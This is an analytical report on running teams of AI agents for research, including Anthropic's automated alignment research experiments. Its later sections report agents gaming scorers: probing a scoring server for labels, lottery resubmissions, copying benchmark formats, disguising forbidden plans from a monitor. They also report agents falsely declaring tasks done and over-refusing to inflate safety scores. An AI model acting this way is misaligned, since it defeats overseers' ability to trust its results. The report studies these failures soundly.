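Agents also need information that the team takes for granted. As Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) points out, an agent that searches the web for something that exists only in a company's internal chat is bound to fail. The analysts put their glossary, earlier reports and a list of official legal registers in one folder. They also research three countries by hand, add one of the results to the folder as an example of good work, and keep the other two back as a test.

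### Dividing the work

A project that covers 30 countries divides naturally into 30 assignments, one per country. Other projects are harder to split, and for these people mostly use one of three arrangements: a lead agent with sub-agents, independent attempts at the same task, or an author with a reviewer.

A lead agent plans the work, gives parts of it to sub-agents and combines what they return. Anthropic built the Research feature of its Claude chatbot this way. On the company's own test, Claude Opus 4 with a team of cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. The team found the answers by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed. Each sub-agent also has its own context window, the amount of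 text a model can process at once, so together they can read more than one agent could.

Extra agents cost money because developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. Anthropic found that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many as a chat. If every token costs the same, a team costs nearly four times as much as one agent. In a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, so much of a team's advantage may simply come from using more tokens.

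Teams of agents can lose their advantage over single agents when both have the same computing budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two on questions that require combining several facts, with the same budget of thinking tokens, and the single agents did better. In the broadest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, alone and in four kinds of team, on six sets of tasks, with the same tools, instructions and total computing budget for every arrangement. On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied enormously.

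A lead agent with sub-agents raised the average score on financial analysis from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. One agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Crafting a wall there takes three quick steps, each depending on the one before. One team assigned an agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, but only the third did useful work. Teams also did 2% to 15% worse at fixing software.

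Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens to match a single agent's performance. These figures come from 2025 models in teams of at most four. The formula behind the 45% threshold explains little more than a third of the variation in scores, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement of agents in 87% of the cases not used to fit it. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, 2026) also found that the best number of agents depends on the task. In Li's experiments, the agents all used the same model and worked one after another, and the losses came more from the effort of coordination than from the length of the text.

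An equal token budget may be the wrong comparison for a small team. If tokens are cheap and an analyst's hours are scarce, paying four times as much for a draft that needs less correction can be worthwhile. But the Minecraft result is a good reason not to split work whose steps depend on one another. The institute can give each country to a different agent, but one person should make the final comparison because it depends on all 30.

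Sub-agents need more detailed instructions than people tend to expect. Anthropic's lead agents at first gave assignments as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It also had to add rules about how many agents and tool calls to use, because early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question. Under these rules, the lead agent assigns one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four agents with 10 to 15 calls each to make a direct comparison, and possibly more than ten agents to do complex research.

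### Independent attempts and reviewers

Several agents can also attempt the same task separately, and a vote, a test or a person then selects an answer. Kim and colleagues' figures for "independent" agents don't measure this well, because their software joined the agents' answers together without voting on or comparing them. Selecting an answer requires a way to recognise the better one, as Arcadia's blog post run illustrates.

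It also requires agents that make different mistakes. If $N$ agents are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, a standard formula in statistics gives the number of fully independent agents they are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.3 between agents, ten provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent agents, and a hundred provide only as much as 3.3. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to find out whether a team of agents has such a limit. The method estimates a number, $\beta$, from how much the agents' answers and errors overlap. If $\beta$ is near zero, more agents will soon add nothing, but if it is clearly positive, they continue to add independent evidence. The same measure can show whether mixing models from different companies helps.

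The institute has two agents research each country, using models from different companies. Neither agent sees the other's answers. This doubles the token bill, but the agents' disagreements are a good guide to where the analysts should look first.

Another way to divide the work is to have one agent write something and a second look for faults, which the first then corrects. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes how the company's Claude Code team uses Claude in both roles. Claude helps write every change to the team's code, and in review it handles style, catches bugs and fixes them.

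Kim and colleagues did not test pairs of this kind, but some of their lead agents checked sub-agents' work before combining it. The researchers used logs to estimate how much extra work errors caused. By this measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and teams with a lead agent 4.4 times. This is limited evidence for review, because the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification didn't help to predict performance once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams.

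A reviewer is probably most useful when it has a narrow question to answer. In the last step of Anthropic's Research feature, a separate agent finds the source passage that supports each claim. In a METR tabletop exercise that Kwa (2026) ran about working with much stronger AI, Tom Cunningham imagined asking for tables that mark each claim with a tick or a cross to show the result of an independent agent's audit. The institute's reviewer opens every link, looks for the quoted passage and compares it with the entry. Where the answer is "none found", it searches for a rule that the other agents missed.

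### Running the agents and checking their work

Before the full run, the analysts test everything on the two countries they kept back. Anthropic started with about 20 test questions, because early on a small change to the instructions can raise the success rate from 30% to 80%, and an improvement that large is visible without hundreds of cases. In the institute's test, one agent counts a general product-safety law that never mentions AI. The analysts rewrite the fourth rule to cover every general law and run the test again.

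Agents often declare a job finished when it isn't. When Greenblatt began automating safety projects with Claude Opus 4.5, the model regularly skipped large parts of a task. He got around this with better instructions and his own orchestrator, a scaffold that manages many agents. In a comment under *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he explained that the scaffold mostly breaks tasks into smaller ones, which he considers practically necessary for good results with current AI. The system has since completed relatively straightforward projects that might take a person from a day to a few weeks. The agents' poor judgement then became his biggest obstacle, and he often makes up for it by having them do far more work than a sensible person would.

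Greenblatt expects agents to do much better on a long project if a person spends about 15 minutes a day giving them tips. Some of the agents' mistakes come from losing sight of the larger goal, and a person can spot these even with little knowledge of the details. But he also finds that agents aren't very good at using the advice.

Long runs also fail for ordinary technical reasons. Anthropic's system saves its progress regularly so it can resume after a failure instead of starting again. The lead agent stores its plan in a separate memory because it loses part of any conversation longer than 200,000 tokens. The institute's agents save their work on each country in a separate file, so a crash loses at most one country's work.

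Checking is harder, partly because there is so much to check. An Arcadia researcher thought one run had gone well, with every agent focused on useful work, but on looking closer found that several had cut corners. The same team wrote off another run and later found that it contained some real research. The agents' reports also become harder to read as a run goes on, because the agents fill them with abbreviations that only somebody who has followed every step can understand.

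Arcadia Impact monitors its agents with what it calls check-ins. Its software copies an agent's conversation mid-run and asks the copy what it is working on, which leaves the original undisturbed. Another model then scores, from 0 to 100, how well the agent's stated aim and its behaviour match what the researcher wanted. The team has found check-ins surprisingly effective but warns that an agent could lie in them. A reader of its account suggested comparing the answers with the agent's submissions, which record what it did. Another reader proposed that agents submit instructions instead of finished solutions. A second agent would carry them out, and only its result would get a score, so the instructions would have to be clear enough for a person to follow too.

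At the institute, agents have covered the 27 remaining countries, which makes 216 entries. The two sets of answers differ on 36 of them, and an analyst settles each one by reading the law. She also checks a random sample of 40 from the 180 entries where the agents agree. Finding no mistakes there would be only partly reassuring, because if 12 of the 180 entries were wrong, the sample would still miss all 12 about 4% of the time. She therefore separately checks the entries that matter most to the conclusion, and writes to local lawyers in the five countries it depends on.

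People also notice patterns that automated checks miss. Anthropic's testers saw that early agents tended to choose low-quality websites designed to rank well in search engines over academic papers that ranked lower. Better guidance on sources helped fix this. An analyst at the institute might similarly notice that every "none found" result comes from a country whose legal register has no English version.

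### Merging the results and keeping the lessons

A table can mislead even when every entry is correct. One agent might write a deadline as "three working days", another as "72 hours" and a third as "without delay", and a reader can't sort these. The analysts add a column in hours, keep the original wording beside it and leave the hours blank where a law gives no number. They treat "serious incident" the same way, since one country might define it by deaths and another by financial loss.

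The analysts also need their corrections to carry over to later work. Cunningham asked how generally an agent should apply a piece of feedback and what should happen if the feedback was wrong, and both questions remain open. For example, an analyst might tell an agent to ignore a ministry's guidelines because they aren't binding. If the agent stores this as "ignore guidelines", it may later discard guidelines that a court has made binding. The analysts therefore record each correction with its reason, its date and the case that led to it, and add the case to their tests. If a correction proves wrong, they can find and remove it.

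Agents can improve the descriptions of tools that other agents use. Anthropic had one agent try a badly described tool dozens of times, then rewrite the description to prevent the mistakes it had made. Agents that later used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

The human work at the institute adds up as follows.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the specification | 4 |
| Researching three countries by hand | 12 |
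| Testing and correcting the specification | 2 |
| Watching the full run | 1 |
| Settling 36 disagreements, at 5 minutes each | 3 |
| Checking 40 entries where the agents agree, at 6 minutes each | 4 |
| Searching again in nine countries with no rule found, at 20 minutes each | 3 |
| Writing to local lawyers | 3 |
| Comparing the countries and writing the report | 10 |
| Recording corrections | 1 |
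| Total | 43 |

Doing everything by hand would take 137 hours: 120 for the 30 countries and 17 for the specification, the lawyers and the report. The agents save about two thirds of that time, but the saving depends heavily on how long the expert needs per country. An expert who needed only one hour per country could do the whole project in 47 hours by hand or 34 with agents. Disagreements matter less, since settling them would add six hours if the two sets of answers differed on half of the entries. Next year's update should need at most 25 hours, because the specification, the examples and the tests already exist.

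### Preparing the organisation

*Building AI Research Fleets* (Goldhaber and Hoogland, 2025) mainly argues that organising the work of many agents is largely a management problem. It compares the idea of an artificial scientist to that of a mechanical craftsman. The industrial revolution broke craft work into specialised, repeatable tasks on an assembly line instead of producing mechanical craftsmen, and factories then needed new methods of management, training and quality control. Trading firms similarly had to build new risk-management systems when they automated trading. Goldhaber and Hoogland describe an "institutional overhang", in which AI improves faster than organisations learn to work around its weaknesses.

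Goldhaber and Hoogland envision every researcher becoming a kind of middle manager. Agents that lead projects would send updates and ask for guidance, so people would spend less time writing prompts and more time answering agents' questions. Thousands of agents might test slight variations of one idea, with almost all of them failing. Goldhaber and Hoogland see this apparent waste as an advantage because it lets researchers explore many paths at once. That seems right when a test can easily identify the few successes, but if a person has to read every attempt, reviewing a thousand failures would use up the time the agents were supposed to save.

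Their case rests mostly on historical analogies, but the METR transcripts fit it fairly well. Seven people at one organisation used the same coding agent in the same month, and one of them kept about twice as many agents busy as most of his colleagues, though the difference could also come from the kind of work each person had. One sceptical reader of the original post pointed out that much of the automation in finance consists of ordinary tools and plug-ins, and expected AI safety to use a similar mixture. Another sceptic thought that safety researchers could learn most of what they need from people who automate other fields, and that a lack of grantmaking capacity was the more serious obstacle.

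Goldhaber and Hoogland's practical advice is useful even to someone who doubts the larger vision. They recommend keeping documentation up to date, code in one place and notes in a few long documents, so that an agent can easily load what it needs. Forethought also recommends standard templates and collections of good work. Goldhaber and Hoogland want researchers to spend some time on automation every week, and teams to experiment with agents and share what they learn. They advise starting from the way a team already works rather than from an ideal design.

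Goldhaber and Hoogland also want one named person to be "end-responsible" for automation. In a two-person institute, that person would keep the specification, the tests and the record of corrections, so that the other always knows which version to use. Goldhaber and Hoogland say organisations should tolerate some early mistakes and use them to improve quality control, but shouldn't trust AI blindly. They also advise people to keep reading human writing from before 2023 to preserve their sense of quality.

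Habits matter as well as documents. When a question comes up, Anthropic's Claude Code team also asks whether the answer can be automated. The team's manager used to read through customer feedback every morning, and now Claude summarises it automatically. Anthropic sells the tool and so has an interest in telling such stories, but a small team can try the habit with little effort.

Employees may be less enthusiastic about agents if they suspect they are training their replacements. Goldhaber has urged leaders of safety organisations to think about how to pay staff if AI automates most intellectual work within 5 to 15 years. Employees might receive shares, or an agreement about what happens to them in particular scenarios. Software that records people's work could make agents more useful, but staff have reason to distrust it unless the organisation makes a credible promise about how it will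 use the recordings. Goldhaber also recommends that leaders decide whether to change plans with each major development in AI or commit early to one course, and make sure everyone on the team knows which they have chosen.

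## Agents doing technical safety research

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research distinguishes two ways of automating safety research. In pipeline automation, people design a process and AI carries it out repeatedly. In research automation, AI does the research itself, including coming up with the ideas. When he drew this distinction, Hobbhahn thought people could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

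Hobbhahn's examples of pipelines are jobs with many similar steps. Models can write test questions about other models' behaviour, as Anthropic showed in 2022, and he imagines specialised systems that build and maintain millions of good tests. Models can also search for prompts that make another model misbehave. Much of the work in interpretability becomes repetitive once a person has settled the conceptual question.

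Monitoring also suits a pipeline. Suppose one model works on a realistic computer task and sometimes does something forbidden, such as writing a particular string to a file, while a second model monitors it and flags violations. Software can check whether the string is in the file, so nobody has to read the transcript to find out whether the monitor was right. Hobbhahn thinks somebody could spend over $1 million on computing power for a game like this and keep getting better monitors. He expects less from pipelines in scalable oversight, where he thinks ideas are scarcer than labour.

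Two Anthropic experiments in 2026 went beyond pipelines by having agents come up with the ideas, run the experiments and decide what to try next, but people had chosen the problem and built the scoring method.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI becomes more capable than people, people will have to train it using judgements worse than its own. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small model supervise a larger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the teacher and one with 4 billion as the student. For each pair of chatbot answers, the teacher labelled the one it predicted people would prefer. The student had to learn from these labels, many of which were wrong.

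Let $w$ be the teacher's accuracy, $c$ the student's accuracy after training on correct labels, and $s$ its accuracy after training with only the teacher's help. The score is the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

The score runs from 0, for a student that only matches its teacher, to 1, for a student that does as well as one trained on the correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on the correct labels were right 80% of the time, a student that was right 65% of the time would score 0.25.

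Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which scored 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace, the code for the human baselines, a forum for sharing results and a remote server that scored its predictions. Each also started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. A fixed workflow also held them back. Agents that could choose their own steps tended to test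 an idea using little compute before starting a full training run.

The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' ability. They could submit without limit, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The human baseline was also modest, because the two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and spent far more hours on the problem.

Some agents also got around the problem in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On maths questions, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Agents also extracted correct labels from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped the tricks only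 when the limit was as strict as around 10 submissions in hundreds of hours.

The team tested whether two of the ideas worked on new maths and coding data, adjusting the settings but not the methods. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about twice the human baseline on coding. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding.

The team then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates where the weak teacher is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels using the strong model's own preferences between answers. It gained half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels, possibly because the team measured them only by asking for a one-letter choice. Anthropic calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues call it one of the top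 ideas and give it a score of 0.78. The failure is therefore little evidence of whether the method that scored 0.97 would work on a production model.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of a safety team. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that make small open models behave better. They chose ten well-known kinds of bad behaviour and gave each to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8.

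Before a team started, four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote a short recipe for each method they found. Every agent in the team then repeated the following loop for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped rising:

1. Read the survey, the team's leaderboard and a file of its own earlier attempts, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper explaining the method and the reason it should work, before seeing any results.
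3. Submit the code to a monitor, another copy of Opus 4.8, which checks it against the rules and against the paper.
4. Train the model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres.
5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result and the code for the other agents.

The rules forbade training on any test data or on answers from Opus 4.8 or other larger models. Otherwise an agent could have taught the small model to imitate Claude. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions.

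Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores $b$ on a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, and the trained model scores $s$, training has closed the fraction $(s-b)/(1-b)$ of the gap. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of it. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions:

$$G = (g_1 \times g_2 \times \dots \times g_n)^{1/n}$$

This heavily penalises methods that neglect any one benchmark. A method that closes 60% of the gap on all three benchmarks scores 60%, but one that closes 90% on two and nothing on the third scores zero.

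The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Failure | What the model does | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure, though it gives the true answer otherwise | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% |
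| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that has a clever disguise | Phi-4-mini | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% |
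| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

The percentages don't rank the problems by difficulty, because the models and benchmarks differ and the researchers picked models with plenty of room to improve.

One example of what the agents produced is the winning method against deception. When asked neutrally, Gemma correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may name Sydney if the user offers a tip for an answer they like or asks it to continue a text that contains the mistake. The agent collected Gemma's answers to neutral questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. Such training could teach a model to contradict everything, so the agent added pairs of otherwise identical prompts, one with a true statement that Gemma had to accept and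 one with a false statement that it had to correct.

### How well the fixes hold up

A method can do well on the benchmarks it was built for and nowhere else, so Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark per behaviour hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The team also repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains carried over. The largest had about 14 billion parameters, which is still small.

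The toughest test used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents a situation, talks to the model under test and grades its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On prompt injection, the winning method improved the grade from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but improved the Petri grade only from 7.5 to 5.7, little more than a quarter of the way to 1. A nonprofit that saw only the benchmark score would greatly overestimate how much that model had improved.

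Using several benchmarks seems essential. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with a single benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but it closed only 2% on one of the two other benchmarks and widened the gap on the other. Similarly, three teams that each worked on one jailbreak benchmark produced methods that made almost no difference, on average, on benchmarks the teams hadn't used.

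The fixes also lowered the models' scores on some capability tests, although Anthropic announced that the agents had improved the models without degrading their capabilities. The paper's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The automatic check passed these methods because it had too few test questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The method with the best safety score, 96% on reward hacking, also lowered its model's maths score by 10 points.

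Chen and colleagues ran a harder version on two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. Twelve agents per model worked for a week to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The average Petri score improved from 6.2 to 4.9 on the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 on the larger one.

Models in these runs could also score well on safety by refusing too many harmless requests. The agents' highest-scoring models did this, and the researchers had set up a check to reject them. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best score that passed the check was 22 out of 100, while a model that failed it had reached 48. Without the check, the agents would have delivered a much less useful model. Fixing one kind of behaviour rarely made another noticeably worse, and the conflict was mostly between safety and helpfulness.

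### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

In these tests, a strong model improved weaker ones. People who hope to use each generation of AI to align the next need weaker models to improve stronger ones, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is the slightly weaker model, scoring 156 to 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The early Opus had been through some alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release.

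Sonnet 5 could change the training data but not the training method, and it tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri grade on the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. That dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, which Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. Training the open model Tülu 3 took roughly 300,000 comparisons between answers, and training Llama 2-Chat, also an open model, took over 1.4 million.

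This is the study's most important result for anyone who hopes AI can align its successors, but it is the easiest to overrate. Sonnet 5 could choose the best of 50 attempts using the same kind of audit that produced the final score. The comparison of dataset sizes means little, because Anthropic's full training has to cover far more than ten behaviours. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive the long reinforcement learning (training by reward) that a new model may go through afterwards.

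### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. The researchers submitted 30 proposals on seven of the problems and had up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and a team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

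The comparison is very uneven because the researchers could not revise their proposals, while the agents saw the score of every attempt and could try again. The researchers wrote down a method, and the study's team coded it, trained the model and recorded the score. A typical team of agents made more than 150 attempts, and the best of so many noisy scores will also be somewhat too high, as with Arcadia Impact's blog post.

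The scoring rule made a single attempt even riskier. A proposal scores zero if it neglects one benchmark or fails one capability check, but an agent that gets a zero can find and fix the fault within an hour. All nine human proposals on reward hacking and social bias scored zero, so the agents took the lead on those problems with their first acceptable method that scored above zero. On the four problems where an acceptable human proposal scored above zero, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to take the lead.

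One researcher's proposal on deception included instructions for what to do if the training was too weak or damaged the model's capabilities, because the researcher would never see the results. Its main idea, training Gemma on its own honest answers, was the same as in the agents' winning method. The best human proposal on deception closed 68% of the gap, not far behind the agents' 82%, and a few rounds of revision might well have put it ahead.

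Chen and colleagues acknowledge most of this and don't treat the result as a direct contest. They think it supports a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. The costs also support this division. An agent used about $4 of inference per hour, while the researchers earned $150 per hour, so a proposal that took a researcher a full day cost $1,200. That would pay for the inference for about 300 agent-hours, but not for the GPUs.

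### Thirty-nine suspected cases of cheating

After the runs, Opus 4.8 read the transcripts of 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and identified 39 suspected cases of cheating, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases involved more than one of these behaviours.

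None of the 39 cases of cheating became a winning method, and only one, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Still, a rate of 2.4% means three or four cases on average in a run of 150 attempts. The true rate could be higher, because the model that checked for cheating was the same model as the agents and relied partly on what they wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that future models' intentions may be less visible in their reasoning.

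### A narrower title

Chen and colleagues later retitled their paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title drops the word "reliably", and "well-characterized" limits the claim to problems that are already defined and measurable.

Chen and colleagues made similar changes in the text. They first described the agents' methods as "preserving general capability" and later changed this to "largely preserving". The web version from August already had the softer wording under the old title, so they evidently revised the paper in stages. The new abstract also specifies that the human researchers developed "one-shot" methods. The introduction originally contrasted an objective benchmark with a fallible human, and now contrasts tests chosen in advance with open-ended human judgement.

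The main results stayed the same, and the appendix had mentioned the loss in following instructions from the start. The new wording describes the evidence better. The change matters to people outside Anthropic because many of the problems they worry about most are not well characterised. A new model may behave badly in a way nobody has seen, or so rarely that no benchmark would catch it, and then agents have no score to improve. Bowkis and colleagues warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating research without clear measures can be dangerous.

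### Does the work still need human taste?

Researchers use the word "taste" for a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. In a narrow test of its value, Chen and colleagues gave 30 teams of agents one human proposal each as a starting point and let 30 other teams choose their own. Both groups did about equally well. Giving the five agents in a team five different human proposals didn't help either. These teams began with a wider range of methods, but within about 20 attempts they were back to similar ones.

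This seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting points helped a lot. One possible explanation is that every team in August began with a survey of the research, which already provided plenty of good ideas. The agents did follow the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published approach. Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another model judged surprising. In Petri audits, the resulting method was much safer on power seeking than the method that usually won, but worse on sycophancy.

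A month before the first of these experiments, David Demitri Africa argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026) that AI was rapidly automating the technical execution of alignment research but not its most important parts: turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. He thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months and wanted funders to stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments.

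Leike, who also worked on the April experiment, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, he suggests letting models try many things, including some that a researcher with good taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having models replicate the most interesting ones many times. The two experiments support him on choosing methods, because a team that can run 150 attempts doesn't need to pick the right method first.

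They don't really test Africa's claim, because people did the part he considers hard. Chen and colleagues decided what counts as deception or sycophancy and found several independent ways to measure it. They also read roughly 25 questions and 25 model responses from every benchmark before accepting it. When the agents had only one benchmark, their work was nearly useless outside it. So Africa seems right about where people are still needed, at least for now. Hobbhahn gives similar advice, and expects researchers to spend more time writing detailed proposals and building measures that are hard to game, and less time running experiments.

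### What a nonprofit could repeat

Neither Anthropic study seems to have been independently replicated yet, although both research teams published their code. The closest outside work is Arcadia Impact's, which uses fleets of agents about as large as the teams in the August study. Its agents also resubmitted unchanged work, so this behaviour is probably not specific to Anthropic's set-up.

Weak-to-strong research doesn't require a large company. EleutherAI, a group that works on open models, ran similar experiments with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. The student did better than its teacher on all 21 datasets, but most attempts to improve the method failed. The researchers did not use agents, but an outside group could give agents the same problem and compare their ideas with the attempts that failed.

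The table gives rough costs for the parts of the two Anthropic studies. It assumes that a GPU costs $4 an hour to rent and, for the August runs, that agents still cost $4 an hour. For the runs on small models, it also assumes that scoring takes as much GPU time as training.

| Part | What it requires | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| The April experiment | 9 agents for 800 hours in total | $18,000 |
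| One alignment failure on a small model | 5 agents and 10 GPUs for 48 hours | $3,000 |
| All ten failures | The same, ten times | $29,000 |
| The human proposals | 30 proposals, 8 hours each at $150 an hour | $36,000 |
| One run on a 32- or 72-billion model | 12 agents and 96 GPUs for a week | $73,000 |
| The test on Claude Opus 4.8 | A model that Anthropic never released | Impossible without Anthropic |

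The estimates leave out the monitor, the Petri audits and the salaries of the people who set everything up, so the full cost for one failure might be two or three times as high. A small organisation could still afford that, and it would be a tiny fraction of the $100 million grants that Hobbhahn has proposed. A shorter run may also be good enough. On the two behaviours where Chen and colleagues checked, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did almost as well as the winner in Petri audits.

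Money would be better spent on repeating a run several times than on making it longer. When the researchers removed parts of the agents' set-up to see which ones mattered, the sycophancy score varied between 17% and 29%, but repeated runs of the same set-up differed by even more. A nonprofit that ran each version once could easily mistake chance variation for a better method.

The most useful experiment might be a contest in which people can also revise their work, which Chen and colleagues did not run. Seven researchers could each spend a 40-hour week on one of the seven problems, with the same benchmarks and as many attempts as they could fit in. At the study's rate, they would be paid $42,000 in total. Some could use agents to write the code and run the training, as a safety team probably would in practice. A nonprofit with less money could build three or four good benchmarks for a failure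 that has none and let one team of agents work on it for two days.

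## Agents doing strategy, forecasting and policy analysis

No program can score an answer to the question of whether a treaty to slow AI down would make the world safer, and by the time events settle the question, the advice will be useless. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual, meaning that people have no access to the true answer and no agreed method for finding it, but can make progress by weighing arguments. Philosophy is the standard example. The post that announced the dataset, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, also counts forecasts of the far future and many questions in AI safety as conceptual.

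### Why this work is harder to automate than coding

Strategy has no equivalent of the automatic tests that developers use to train coding models. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* points out that correct answers are hard to produce and that training data contains few examples of great macrostrategic thinking. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, but few people are good at strategy, so the ratings may not be worth learning from. Forethought therefore expects models' judgement in philosophy and strategy to keep lagging behind skills that are easier to train.

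Models' training in maths and coding doesn't seem to carry over to this kind of work. When Cooper and colleagues let models reason at length before rating philosophical arguments, the ratings sometimes got better and sometimes got worse, usually by very little.

Some strategic work is easier to score. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, sorts strategic questions by how much causal reasoning they require. The table applies the paper's four levels to a hypothetical policy group.

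| Level | General question | The policy group's question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What will happen if this continues? | Will the legislature pass the AI bill this year? |
| 2 | What happens if we do X? | Will another round of briefings win votes? |
| 3 | What would happen if we did Y instead? | Would inspections like those for nuclear weapons work for data centres? |
| 4 | What would make Z possible? | What arrangement could let two rival governments stop racing? |

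The essay predicts that AI will enter strategy through the tasks where its performance is easiest to measure, regardless of how deep the reasoning is. A forecast about a bill can be scored once the legislature votes, but nobody can observe how a race between two governments would have gone under a plan they both rejected. At every level, the essay leaves people to frame the problem and, for now, to commit to a course of action.

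### Forethought's plan for automated macrostrategy

Forethought wants AI to take on the harder questions too. Its examples include designing rights and institutions for digital beings, finding the risks of emerging technologies early, and producing new ideas as important as acausal trade (cooperation between parties who can't communicate but can reason about each other's choices). It also wants somebody to write a detailed plan for increasing the output of macrostrategy research 100-fold.

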